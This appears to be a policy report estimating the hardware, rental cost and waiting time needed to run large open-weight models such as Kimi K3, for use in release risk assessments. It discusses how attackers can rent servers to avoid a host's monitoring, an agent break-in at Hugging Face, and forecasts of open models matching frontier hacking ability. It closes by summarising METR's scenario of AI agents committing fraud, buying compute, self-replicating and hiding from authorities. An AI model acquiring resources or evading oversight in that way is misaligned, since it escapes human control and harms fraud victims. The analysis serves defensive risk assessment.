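Rising memory prices have recently reduced the number of people who can afford the more expensive hardware in the table. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and by October 2026 it cost $7,300 to $8,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. A 512 GB Mac Studio cost $9,499 in March 2025, less than half its current price, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Prices of smaller cards rose much less. Spider's Web's *Sprawdziłem ceny GeForce RTX 5090. Przeraziłem się* (2026),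 a survey of Polish shops, found the RTX 5080 at 7,000 to 8,000 złoty, up from 5,000 to 6,000 half a year earlier, while the price of the 5090 had more than tripled. People who bought before the shortage still have their machines, so current prices are a poor guide to how many are in use.

One product is meant to fill the wide gap between the 512 GB Mac and the B300 server. TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but* describes a $30,000 machine for running K3 that stores the model on sixteen fast solid-state drives and has 128 GB of memory on four graphics cards. Its maker claims 40 tokens a second, which nobody outside the company has tested. TechRadar calculates that the drives alone could supply about four, but this is probably too pessimistic. The parameters that K3 uses for every token would fit on the graphics cards, leaving about 26 GB of experts to read from the drives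 for each token. At 238 GB a second this takes 0.11 seconds, so about eight tokens a second is realistic without further tricks. To reach 40, the cards would have to hold most of the experts that each token needs, but they have room for only a small fraction of the model's experts.

### What it costs to rent

Renting replaces the purchase price with an hourly bill. These are recent prices for servers with eight accelerators:

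| Server | One hour | One day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, average of actual deals, October | $21.92 | $526 | $15,782 |
| Eight H100s, Amazon, prepaid | $47.76 | $1,146 | $34,385 |
| Eight H200s, CoreWeave, July | $50.44 | $1,211 | $36,317 |
| Eight B300s, market estimate, November | $86.80 | $2,083 | $62,496 |

The October and November figures are eight times the per-chip prices in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its B300 price of $10.85 an hour is within the range of $6.88 to $14.24 per chip that the consultancy IntuitionLabs collected from the three largest cloud companies in September. The Amazon price is from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), and the CoreWeave price is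 from Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026).

Of these servers, only the one with B300s can hold K3 as Moonshot released it. What a million tokens cost on it depends almost entirely on how busy the renter keeps it:

| Use of the rented B300 server | Tokens per second, whole server | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 111 | $217 |
| 16 users at once | 603 | $40 |
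| Busy service, at the best published rate per chip | about 21,000 | $1.14 |

vLLM, Umans AI and LMSYS measured the speeds on B300 or closely related chips. The LMSYS speed may count input tokens, and it comes from more than one server. Moonshot sells K3's output at $15 per million tokens, according to *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese column on whether a company should run K3 itself. A renter would have to produce about 1,600 tokens a second around the clock to match that price. The real break-even point is somewhat lower because Moonshot also charges for input.

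Smaller models are much cheaper to serve, but the advertised figures can be misleading. NVIDIA's *Which cloud provider has the best GPU pricing for AI workloads?* (2026) gives a best case of two cents per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b on a B200. One chip rented at the November rate of $9.52 an hour would have to produce 132,000 tokens a second to reach that cost. A renter should expect to pay several times more.

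A person who rents a server therefore usually pays more than a host's customer. The automated attack from the previous section needs ten million tokens, which would take one user 25 hours to generate on the B300 server and cost about $2,170. Moonshot would charge $150 for the same output, but it could read the prompts and close the account. Renting keeps the prompts private from Moonshot and lets the attacker alter the weights without spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on a server.

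The attacker cannot avoid a supplier that records the booking and can refuse it. A booking of eight B300s for one day narrows down what the customer may be doing, since small models don't need such a machine. But a customer who runs a 30-billion-parameter model on a single card looks like thousands of other customers.

One supplier's refusal does little to stop a customer when many suppliers compete. EconoTimes' October sample of advertised H100 prices covered 34 providers, so a customer turned away by one could try 33 others. A shortage can be a stronger barrier. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that almost no capacity was available early in the year. Rents rose 160 percent from January for H200s and 35 percent for H100s, according to investor data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But a shortage keeps out people who cannot pay or wait, who are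 not necessarily the people a regulator worries about.

### Combining several machines

Someone without one large machine may have several smaller ones. In pooled inference, each machine holds part of a model and sends intermediate results to the others. Alternatively, each machine can run its own complete model. IT Brew's *The case for bringing AI compute in-house (and on a road trip)* describes a security executive with four DGX Sparks, each running a different model, so that some write code and another looks for flaws. His machines exchange only text, so an ordinary network is enough.

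The simplest way to pool machines is to give each one a run of consecutive layers. This lets the pool hold a larger model, but it does not produce one user's text any faster, because each token has to pass through the machines one after another. Alternatively, the operator can divide every layer among all the machines, which then read their shares of the weights at the same time. This can be faster, but the machines have to combine their results about twice per layer.

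For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, that means about 160 exchanges per token. These take 8 milliseconds over a direct cable with a delay of 0.05 milliseconds, but more than 6 seconds over the internet with a delay of 40 milliseconds. Giving each of ten households a block of consecutive layers works better, because a token then needs only about ten transfers. The delays still add up to 0.4 seconds, which limits the pool to 2.5 tokens a second however fast the computers are.

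During decode, each transfer is only about 16 kilobytes, so faster broadband hardly helps. But for a 10,000-token prompt, each household has to send about 160 MB to the next, which takes over a minute on a 20-megabit upload connection.

Petals, an early system of this kind, ran a 176-billion-parameter model across volunteers' GPUs at about one token a second, by its developers' measurement. In *DICOMPUTE*, Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) propose a network that sends work to independently owned computers. They work for a company that would benefit from such a network, but they warn against assuming that splitting one model over ordinary internet links works efficiently. Their economic case mostly concerns sending whole requests to separate machines.

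Pooling machines within one room is more practical. Tsai (2026), in *Mac Studio 2026*, quotes Apple's claim that Mac Studios linked by cable run models up to three times as fast as a single one. The 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open takes about 493 GB, which leaves too little working memory on one 512 GB machine, so Meta's setup guide supports two of those machines or four with 256 GB. Either set costs about $44,000.

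Four 512 GB Mac Studios would cost about $89,000 and have 2 TB of memory in total, enough for K3 as released. They could produce at most about 9 tokens a second if each machine held a block of consecutive layers, or about 35 if every layer were divided evenly among them. Real speeds would be lower, and K3's unusual design would need software support on Macs. Still, the four machines cost a fraction of the price of a B300 server, no cloud company is involved, and the order would look to a shop like any other small business purchase.

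Cheaper machines are limited by the speed of the connections between them. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr calculates that K3's weights would fill at least 25 Mac minis with 64 GB of memory each, and notes that these lack the fast connections of data-centre chips.

### Electricity, cooling and skill

Apple's representatives told one journalist that four Mac Studios can run from a single wall outlet. An eight-accelerator server draws too much power for that. IntuitionLabs gives a figure of 14.3 kilowatts, roughly the draw of ten electric heaters, which matches Nvidia's specification for a server with eight B200s. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a month of continuous use costs about $1,500, which is small compared with a rent of $62,496. The difficulty is supplying that much power to the building and removing the heat.

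The Chinese column on K3 estimates that the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends cost about 17 million yuan and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. The power figure works out to 700 watts per accelerator, so it seems to exclude the rest of the servers and the cooling. At the B200 server's rate, 64 accelerators would need about 114 kilowatts. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that a rack of 72 accelerators costs $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run.

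Hobby machines need cooling too. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel specifies forced air at 2.4 to 2.7 metres a second for the Optane memory that one hobbyist used for K3, and the modules shut down at 85 degrees Celsius. Some vendors are trying to make large models easier to house. Skymizer and MiTAC Computing's *Skymizer and MiTAC run 2.8 trillion parameter AI model on server* (2026) announced a demonstration of K3 on one air-cooled server with eight cards and 2 TB of memory, although the companies still had to validate which workloads it supports.

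The skill needed varies as much as the power. Anyone who can install an application can run a small model within minutes, using free programs such as Ollama or LM Studio. Running a large model on several accelerators requires someone who can diagnose memory errors and replace parts of a runtime, as the user with sixteen H200s had to. Renting the accelerators doesn't remove the need for this skill, but buying the model's output from a host does.

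### Who actually runs models themselves

Running a model locally leaves few traces, so the best evidence comes from people who expose their machines by mistake. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelLABS with Censys, which scans the internet, found 175,108 machines exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days.

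Most of these machines did not run steadily. About 36 percent appeared only once, while the 13 percent that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 machines, accounted for nearly 76 percent of all sightings. About 5,000 were capable and were reachable 87 percent of the time on average.

The models were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26 percent of machines, and 72 percent of the compressed formats used 4 bits. A 4-bit model of that size takes roughly 5 to 9 GB, so the typical exposed machine needs only the hardware in the first two rows of the hardware table. Nearly half could call tools, meaning the model could operate other software. At least 201 had standard instructions that removed safety limits, and SentinelLABS considers that an undercount.

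The owners are harder to identify. By one classification, 56 percent of the machines were on networks that include home internet providers. By another, 32 percent were on home and telecom networks and 32 percent were with the largest cloud companies. Between 16 and 19 percent could not be classified. Whether a machine is in a home or with a cloud company matters to a regulator, because often nobody can switch off a home computer remotely.

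The survey misses everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, and everyone who uses another runtime or a firewall. It may also count some machines more than once, since many home connections change address. Counts depend heavily on the method. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found only 10,600 machines, of which 1,500 answered a test prompt. The security firm Cyera estimated about 300,000 in May 2026, according to NewMaxx (2026). The number of people who run models locally is probably much higher than any of these figures.

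Download counts have the opposite problem, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and many people download a model but never run it. But one downloaded copy can also supply a whole company. Model names can mislead too. According to ifanr, when people began running DeepSeek-R1 at home, most used distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, not the full model with 671 billion.

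Figures on business use rarely separate models run locally from open models run on someone else's servers. According to IT Brew, AT&T's chief data and AI officer said in August 2026 that open models made up a quarter of the company's AI use, but that figure doesn't show where the models run. IT Brew also cites a 2025 paper that puts closed models at 80 percent of all usage. If that share is based on hosted traffic, as such figures usually are, it excludes models run locally.

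Individual cases show what one owner can do. Parker Johnston, who works for the technology company Insight, ran four models and more than 30 agents on a single workstation with 748 GB of memory, and reported using 11 million tokens in 90 minutes. That is about 2,000 a second, probably including input, and more tokens than the attack in the earlier example needs. The models were presumably far smaller than K3, since all four had to fit in half the memory that K3 takes. Whether such a machine is dangerous therefore depends on what the smaller models can do, which can't be learned by counting machines.

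## Estimating how long the barrier lasts

Someone who can't afford the hardware for a model today can wait for that model to become cheap to run, or for a smaller model that can do the same work. The first wait could last decades for a model such as Kimi K3, while the second has recently lasted about a year.

A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs both answers. One that keeps its weights closed mostly needs the second, because other companies' smaller models can spread the capability even if its own weights never leak.

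### Waiting for one model to become cheap

The memory that a finished model needs hardly changes, so people who lack the hardware to run it have to wait for better machines. The largest consumer graphics cards went from 24 GB of memory in October 2022 to 32 GB in January 2025, a gain of one third in 27 months. At that pace, K3 would fit on a single card in about 30 years, and the version that Unsloth compressed to 861 GB would fit in about 26. These estimates only extrapolate from past growth, and a maker could put far more memory on a card if it chose to. Other machines are much closer. A 512 GB Mac Studio would need only 1.7 times as much memory to hold the compressed version. But rising memory prices have recently made the wait longer.

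Most of the saving from quantization is available only once, and K3's released files already include it because they are mostly at 4 bits. Better runtimes can make a model faster or stream it from disk, but they don't make the files smaller.

### How a smaller model reaches the same capability

Training a new model can reduce the memory needed much faster. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, reports a claim by Alibaba's Qwen team that this 27-billion-parameter model beat its 397-billion-parameter predecessor, released only two months earlier, on all major coding benchmarks. The larger model's files take 807 GB and the new model's take 55.6 GB, and Willison ran a quantized version of 16.8 GB. The smaller model therefore reduced the memory needed by a factor of 14.5 and quantization by a further 3.3, for a total factor of 48. The claim comes from the developer and covers only coding, so it doesn't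 show that the small model can replace the large one in general.

One method behind such gains is distillation, in which a developer has a large model produce many outputs and trains a smaller one on them. It doesn't take much data by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the amount needed to distill DeepSeek-R1 at around 4 billion tokens. It also gives scores for R1 and four smaller models distilled from it:

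| Model | Total parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

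The 32B model needs about a twentieth of R1's memory and keeps most of its ability. The smallest model still does well on the easier maths, but on GPQA it has lost nearly all of R1's advantage over guessing, which gives 25 percent. According to the essay, a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher probably wouldn't keep the same broad set of abilities. A hundredth of K3 is 28 billion parameters, about the size that fits comfortably on a gaming card. Distillation alone is therefore unlikely to put all of K3's abilities on such a card, although it could well transfer a few.

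Distillation also depends on access to a strong model, and a developer can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers. Some skills seem to need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, so a company that copies outputs still has to do much of this training itself.

Better training can also raise a model's ability without changing its size. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a statement by Z.ai, a Chinese developer, that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. Any machine that could run GLM-5.2 could therefore also run the more capable GLM-5.3.

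Mixture-of-experts designs use more memory to gain speed. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares two models from the same family. The dense Qwen3.5 27B scores 42, while a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scores 37. The mixture-of-experts model needs more memory, but it reads about a ninth as much data per token. It would therefore suit an ordinary laptop with plenty of slow memory better than a gaming card with a little fast memory.

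### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match the best available performance. It first calculated the largest model that would fit on the best consumer card of each period, assuming 4-bit weights and a cache for about 8,000 tokens. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then collected scores for the best open models under the limit and for the best models of any kind, fitted a straight line to each group, and calculated the average time between the lines.

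| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (people vote between two models' answers) | 12.4 months |

The first three results partly overlap, because the Artificial Analysis index included the other two tests. LMArena is the only one based on people's preferences, and it gives the longest lag. Small models were catching up on LMArena, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80. They can't outpace the frontier indefinitely, because a small model that overtook all the others would itself be the frontier.

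Epoch's memory assumptions err in both directions. Epoch assumes a 6.6 GiB cache for 8,000 tokens, more than five times what the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs at 1 byte per number, so many current models have more room than the study allows. But Epoch also notes that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output. By its formula, a cache for that length would lower the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Epoch also counted only models that fit entirely on the card. A user who keeps part of a larger model in ordinary memory could run it somewhat sooner, but would get slower answers.

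Later results agree with the study. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, matched GPT-5's medium setting within about eight months of GPT-5's release. In August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that it scored one point below GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model then two months old.

But models with equal index scores can have different strengths. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 by 55 to 46 on Artificial Analysis' combined score for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using other software. On a test of factual knowledge and avoiding made-up answers, it scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. The 397-billion-parameter model in the same family scored −30, which suggests that size matters for remembering facts. A capability that depends on obscure knowledge will probably take longer to reach a gaming card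 than one that depends on writing code. A local user can partly make up for this by giving the model documents or a search tool.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

For someone with a large server, the relevant gap is between the best closed model and the best open-weight model of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this gap at four months on average, up from three in its October 2025 study.

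In the newer study, Epoch took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It compared the models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. To allow for measurement error, Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and the average gap grows to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

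Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar or slightly longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's list of its studies, *Open-weight models*, gives 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October.

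It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap it measures has narrowed, while the general gap measured by Epoch has widened slightly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. But 6 months is well over half of 8.5, so the GPT-5.2 result falls short of the claimed doubling in speed, and three eras chosen in hindsight are too few to establish a trend.

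A shortage of computing power may keep the gap open. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. The essay tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for only part of such a disadvantage.

### Do public benchmarks make the gap look too small?

Developers can train models on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark. The model's score then rises faster than its usefulness, and an assessor who relies on the score will think open or small models have caught up before they have. Epoch raises this objection to both of its studies. It considers small open models more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, and it cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen.

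Tests that government institutes and researchers run themselves give some idea of how large the error is. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On its simulated attacks, which require a model to get through a network step by step, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months on its test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

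These results suggest adding up to three months to Epoch's four for harder or less familiar work. Some of the difference may come from Epoch's generous rule for catching up. Everyday experience also suggests a longer gap, since Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work even though K3 scored higher on their own set of tests. Measured gaps also leave out closed models that developers haven't released. No comparable private results exist for models that fit on a gaming card, so the right correction for them is unknown and could well be larger.

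### Larger models, expensive memory and longer answers

The best open-weight models are getting bigger, even as small models improve. Llama-3.1-405B, the leading open-weight model in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters. K3 has almost seven times as many, while memory on consumer graphics cards grew by only a third over a similar period. Running the best open-weight model therefore takes more hardware than it did two years ago, although matching the 2024 model's abilities now takes much less.

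The shortage of memory also changes what counts as consumer hardware. Epoch's study priced the RTX 5090 at under $2,500, and it now costs about three times that. A buyer with the same budget today would probably have to settle for a 16 GB card, which by Epoch's assumptions holds about 12 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. The distillation results suggest that a smaller model need not perform much worse on some tasks, since R1's 14-billion-parameter version came within three points of the 32-billion one on all three tests.

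Longer answers raise the hardware requirement for running a given model at a usable speed. In its 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated that average output length was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year for ordinary models and 5 a year for reasoning models. At the rate for reasoning models, a machine would have to become five times faster each year to finish an average answer in the same time.

Users can shorten the output if they accept weaker performance. Artificial Analysis found that turning off reasoning in Qwen3.5 27B cut its output to a quarter of the length and lowered its score from 42 to 37. Longer output can help a model do much harder work. The Decoder reports that when GPT-5.3 Codex's limit was raised from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the hacking tasks it could manage went from those that take a human 3.1 hours to those that take 10.5. On a home computer, the extra tokens could make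 the user wait five times as long.

### Price per token and cost per task

Falling prices are often cited as evidence that AI is becoming available to everyone, and the price of a fixed piece of work can fall quickly. On tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. In its other comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models on other hosts.

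A lower price from a host doesn't mean a user can run the model at home. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters, so someone still has to own or rent a very large machine to run it. The host can charge a low price only because many customers share that machine.

New models also tend to use more tokens per task, so a task can be expensive even when the price per token is low. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba's large model scored 11 points higher than its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index, but its cost per task rose from $0.54 to $1.13. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured costs per task from $0.21 for GPT-5.6 Luna to $0.94 for K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Some tasks cost far more, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on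 versions that hadn't yet received them for roughly $1,000 per attack.

Most of the cost of running Qwen3.8 27B on agent tasks comes from input tokens. Its listed price is $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, but Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives an average cost of $3.53 per task on a newer and different set of tests. Each task takes 28.8 minutes at 64 tokens a second, or about 110,000 output tokens, which cost about 33 cents. Input accounts for nearly all the rest. The model processed roughly 77 input tokens for each output token, probably because agents resend their history.

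A local user has to wait instead. With a 4-bit model file of 16.8 GB, a gaming card that reads 1,800 GB a second needs at least 17 minutes to generate those 110,000 tokens. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second needs more than five hours, plus the time to process the input. The laptop can run the model but would be poorly suited to this kind of work.

### A worked forecast

One past case took 11 months, which is a starting point for an estimate. In March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The open-weight Qwen3-235B reached 145.8 in July, and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 144.9 in February 2026. At 4 bits, the weights of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B take about 19 GB, so they fit on a 32 GB card. Its score is uncertain, however. Epoch AI gives a range of 141.0 to 151.4 and tested a hosted version.

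The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, is a harder case. AISI counts the model's results and those of GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it has seen. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

**An open-weight model should match Mythos Preview 7 to 14 months after its first appearance.** Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months, which would put an equivalent model between August and November 2026. The early part of that range looks too early. GLM-5.3, released in August, was 6 to 7 months behind, which puts it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. If open-weight developers follow the old trend and don't reproduce Mythos Preview's jump in capability, they need another seven months, or 14 in total. AISI warns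 that its measured gap does not predict how soon they will match Mythos Preview. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. His estimate is close to this range, although his company competes with the Chinese developers.

**Getting from an open-weight model to one that runs on a gaming card would take a further 3 to 12 months.** Qwen's small models have come close to much larger ones in about two months, though that comparison is based on public benchmarks. The Gemini example took seven months. The range extends to 12 months because long attacks need planning over many steps and some specialist knowledge, which small models may acquire later.

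| Stage | Earliest | Middle estimate | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First closed model | April 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Open-weight model on a large server | November 2026 | February 2027 | June 2027 |
| Open-weight model on a 32 GB card | February 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 |

These ranges are judgements based on a few cases, not statistical intervals. The outer dates in the last row require both steps to be unusually fast or both to be unusually slow, so a date nearer the middle is more likely.

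The best evidence for earlier dates would be an open-weight model that completes AISI's simulated attacks as reliably as Mythos Preview does. A high score on a public benchmark would count for less. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one such test, CyberGym, but Epoch still placed it months behind. For the second step, the relevant evidence would be a model with under 40 billion parameters that gets as far in those attacks as the large open models do. If small models keep improving at short tasks but stall partway through long ones, the last date should be later.

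Developers' release decisions could matter as much as technical progress. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving toward closed releases. If several leading open-weight developers held back their most capable models for six months, the first step would take about six months longer. If someone stole or published Mythos Preview's own weights, the first step would end immediately, but anyone who obtained the weights would still need hardware large enough to run it.

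## Using running requirements in a deployment risk assessment

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what harm people could do with it and who those people would be. Running requirements mostly help with the second part. Only testing can show whether a model is able to plan an attack, but memory, bandwidth and price determine how many people could get it to do so, how often and how fast. An assessment that uses them has six steps:

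1. Name the harm narrowly enough to estimate the work in it. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, while "breaking into a mid-sized company's network" is something a tester can measure.
2. Estimate how many tokens the harm takes and how soon the attacker needs them.
3. List the people and organisations that can supply that much computing power, whether they own it, rent it or pool it.
4. Note who could have seen or stopped the use on a hosted service and no longer can.
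5. Estimate how long the barrier will hold against people who can't meet the requirement today.
6. Set a date for reassessment, and name the events that would bring it forward.

### Why requirements limit volume more than first use

The second step matters most, because the same hardware can be a serious obstacle to one harm and almost none to another. The waiting time is:

> time = tokens per attempt × number of attempts ÷ tokens per second

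The table applies this to Kimi K3 on two machines from earlier sections, the hobbyist's computer built from old server parts and a server with eight GB300 chips.

| Harm | Hobby machine, 3.11 tokens a second | Eight GB300s, 111 tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of 5,000 tokens | 27 minutes | 45 seconds |
| One automated attack of 10 million tokens | 37 days | 25 hours |
| A thousand agents for 30 days, 52 billion tokens | more than 500 years | too much for one server; takes roughly 4 to 63 |

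K3's size gives hardly any protection against a harm that needs only one good answer. Even the machine with 8 GB of RAM could generate 5,000 tokens in under two days, which is a short wait for somebody who has been planning a crime for months.

The last row covers a thousand agents, each assumed to produce at least 20 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' test implies that eight chips can serve about 260 users at that speed or better. In Umans AI's test, where long prompts arrived all at once, eight chips served 16 users. At the November price for B300 servers, running the thousand agents would therefore cost between $250,000 and $3.9 million a month, and their operator would have to find cloud companies willing to rent out that many servers.

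Repeated attempts can turn a small job into a large one. If a model gets the answer right only once in a thousand tries, the user needs five million tokens, which take 19 days on the hobby machine. The user also has to pick out the right answer from 999 wrong ones. That may take an expert or a laboratory, and it can be a much bigger obstacle than the hardware. A heavily compressed model will usually need more attempts.

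Some harms also have to be done within a limited time. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 moved through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. If each event took 10,000 tokens (a guess), the total was 170 million tokens, or about 790 a second for 60 hours. One or two rented B300 servers running K3 would generate tokens at that rate for roughly $7,000 in total. The hobby machine would need 21 months, which would probably give the defenders time to change their passwords and shut the agents out.

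An assessor should also record the token limit used in the tests. A test that stops at two million tokens may miss an ability that appears at ten million, and someone with a server can run the model that long.

### Three cases side by side

The cases below all concern the same harm, a break-in at a company's network that a model needs ten million tokens to carry out. They assume that each model can do this, which would need testing. Muse Glimmer and K3 are already public, so the first two columns describe the assessment their developers could have made before release. The stolen model is hypothetical. Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, so the table assumes it has five trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, or 2.5 TB.

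| | Publishing Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Publishing Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | Theft of a closed model (5 trillion, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for one copy | One 32 GB gaming card | Eight B300s, or old server parts if slow output is enough | Sixteen B300s |
| Time for 10 million tokens, one user | One to two days | About a day on the server, 37 days on old parts | Probably a day or more |
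| Who can supply it | Owners of a good gaming PC or a 128 GB Mac | Companies, universities, and anyone able to rent for about $2,100 a day | The thief, at about $4,200 a day, and anyone who gets a copy |
| Observation lost | Nearly all | All of the developer's; hosts and cloud companies keep some | All of the developer's, which may not know of the theft |
| How long the barrier holds | No real barrier | 3 to 12 months, until a model on a gaming card can do the same | 4 to 14 months, until an open-weight model can do the same |
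| First reassessment | Before release, since nothing can change afterwards | Three months after release | Immediately, then whenever a strong open-weight model appears |

For Muse Glimmer, the assessment depends almost entirely on what the model can do. The hardware requirements exclude few people with the skill to use its output, and running many agents is also cheap. If one rented H100 can serve 40 agents, a thousand agents need 25 chips and cost about $49,000 a month, a fifth of the lowest estimate for K3. The developer can still filter the training data or train the model to refuse, but users can remove the refusals. If tests before release show that the model can carry out the attack, the developer cannot cite high running requirements as a reason to publish it anyway.

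K3's requirements exclude many people, but mostly those with little money and patience. An attacker with a few thousand dollars can rent a server. The main benefit of K3's size is that it pushes ordinary users toward third-party hosts, where somebody can observe them. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026, so based on the table's range, a model with the same ability that runs on a gaming card could arrive any time from late October 2026 to July 2027. A developer in Moonshot's position should review its risk assessment earlier if someone publishes a compressed version that loses little quality, if server rents halve, or if investigators find the model in a real attack.

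Theft is different because most attackers would fail to steal the model, and running requirements do little to stop those most likely to succeed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes one kind of outside attacker that developers should consider, a team of roughly ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A group with that budget could also rent sixteen B300s for about eight months. A state that steals weights probably owns enough hardware already. An unusual architecture might delay these attackers longer than the hardware requirements would, since they may have to write the software themselves.

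Running requirements do more to limit what happens next. If the thief publishes the weights, the case resembles K3's, except that the model is stronger and each copy needs twice as much hardware. Attacking thousands of targets at once would still take hundreds of chips, and a criminal group without its own data centre would have to get them from someone else.

### When an AI system obtains its own computing power

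In the cases so far, a person decides to run the model. Some researchers also worry that an AI system could acquire computing power on its own and start more copies of itself. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Its scenario begins when a model's weights leave the developer's control through publication, theft or the model's own actions. AI agents then obtain money, buy more computing power, run more copies and hide from the authorities.

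METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents obtaining computing power and running copies of themselves on a large scale. It estimated that if agents captured 5 percent of the market in one common type of email fraud, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also thought agents could probably get past basic customer checks, or buy gaming graphics cards in shops.

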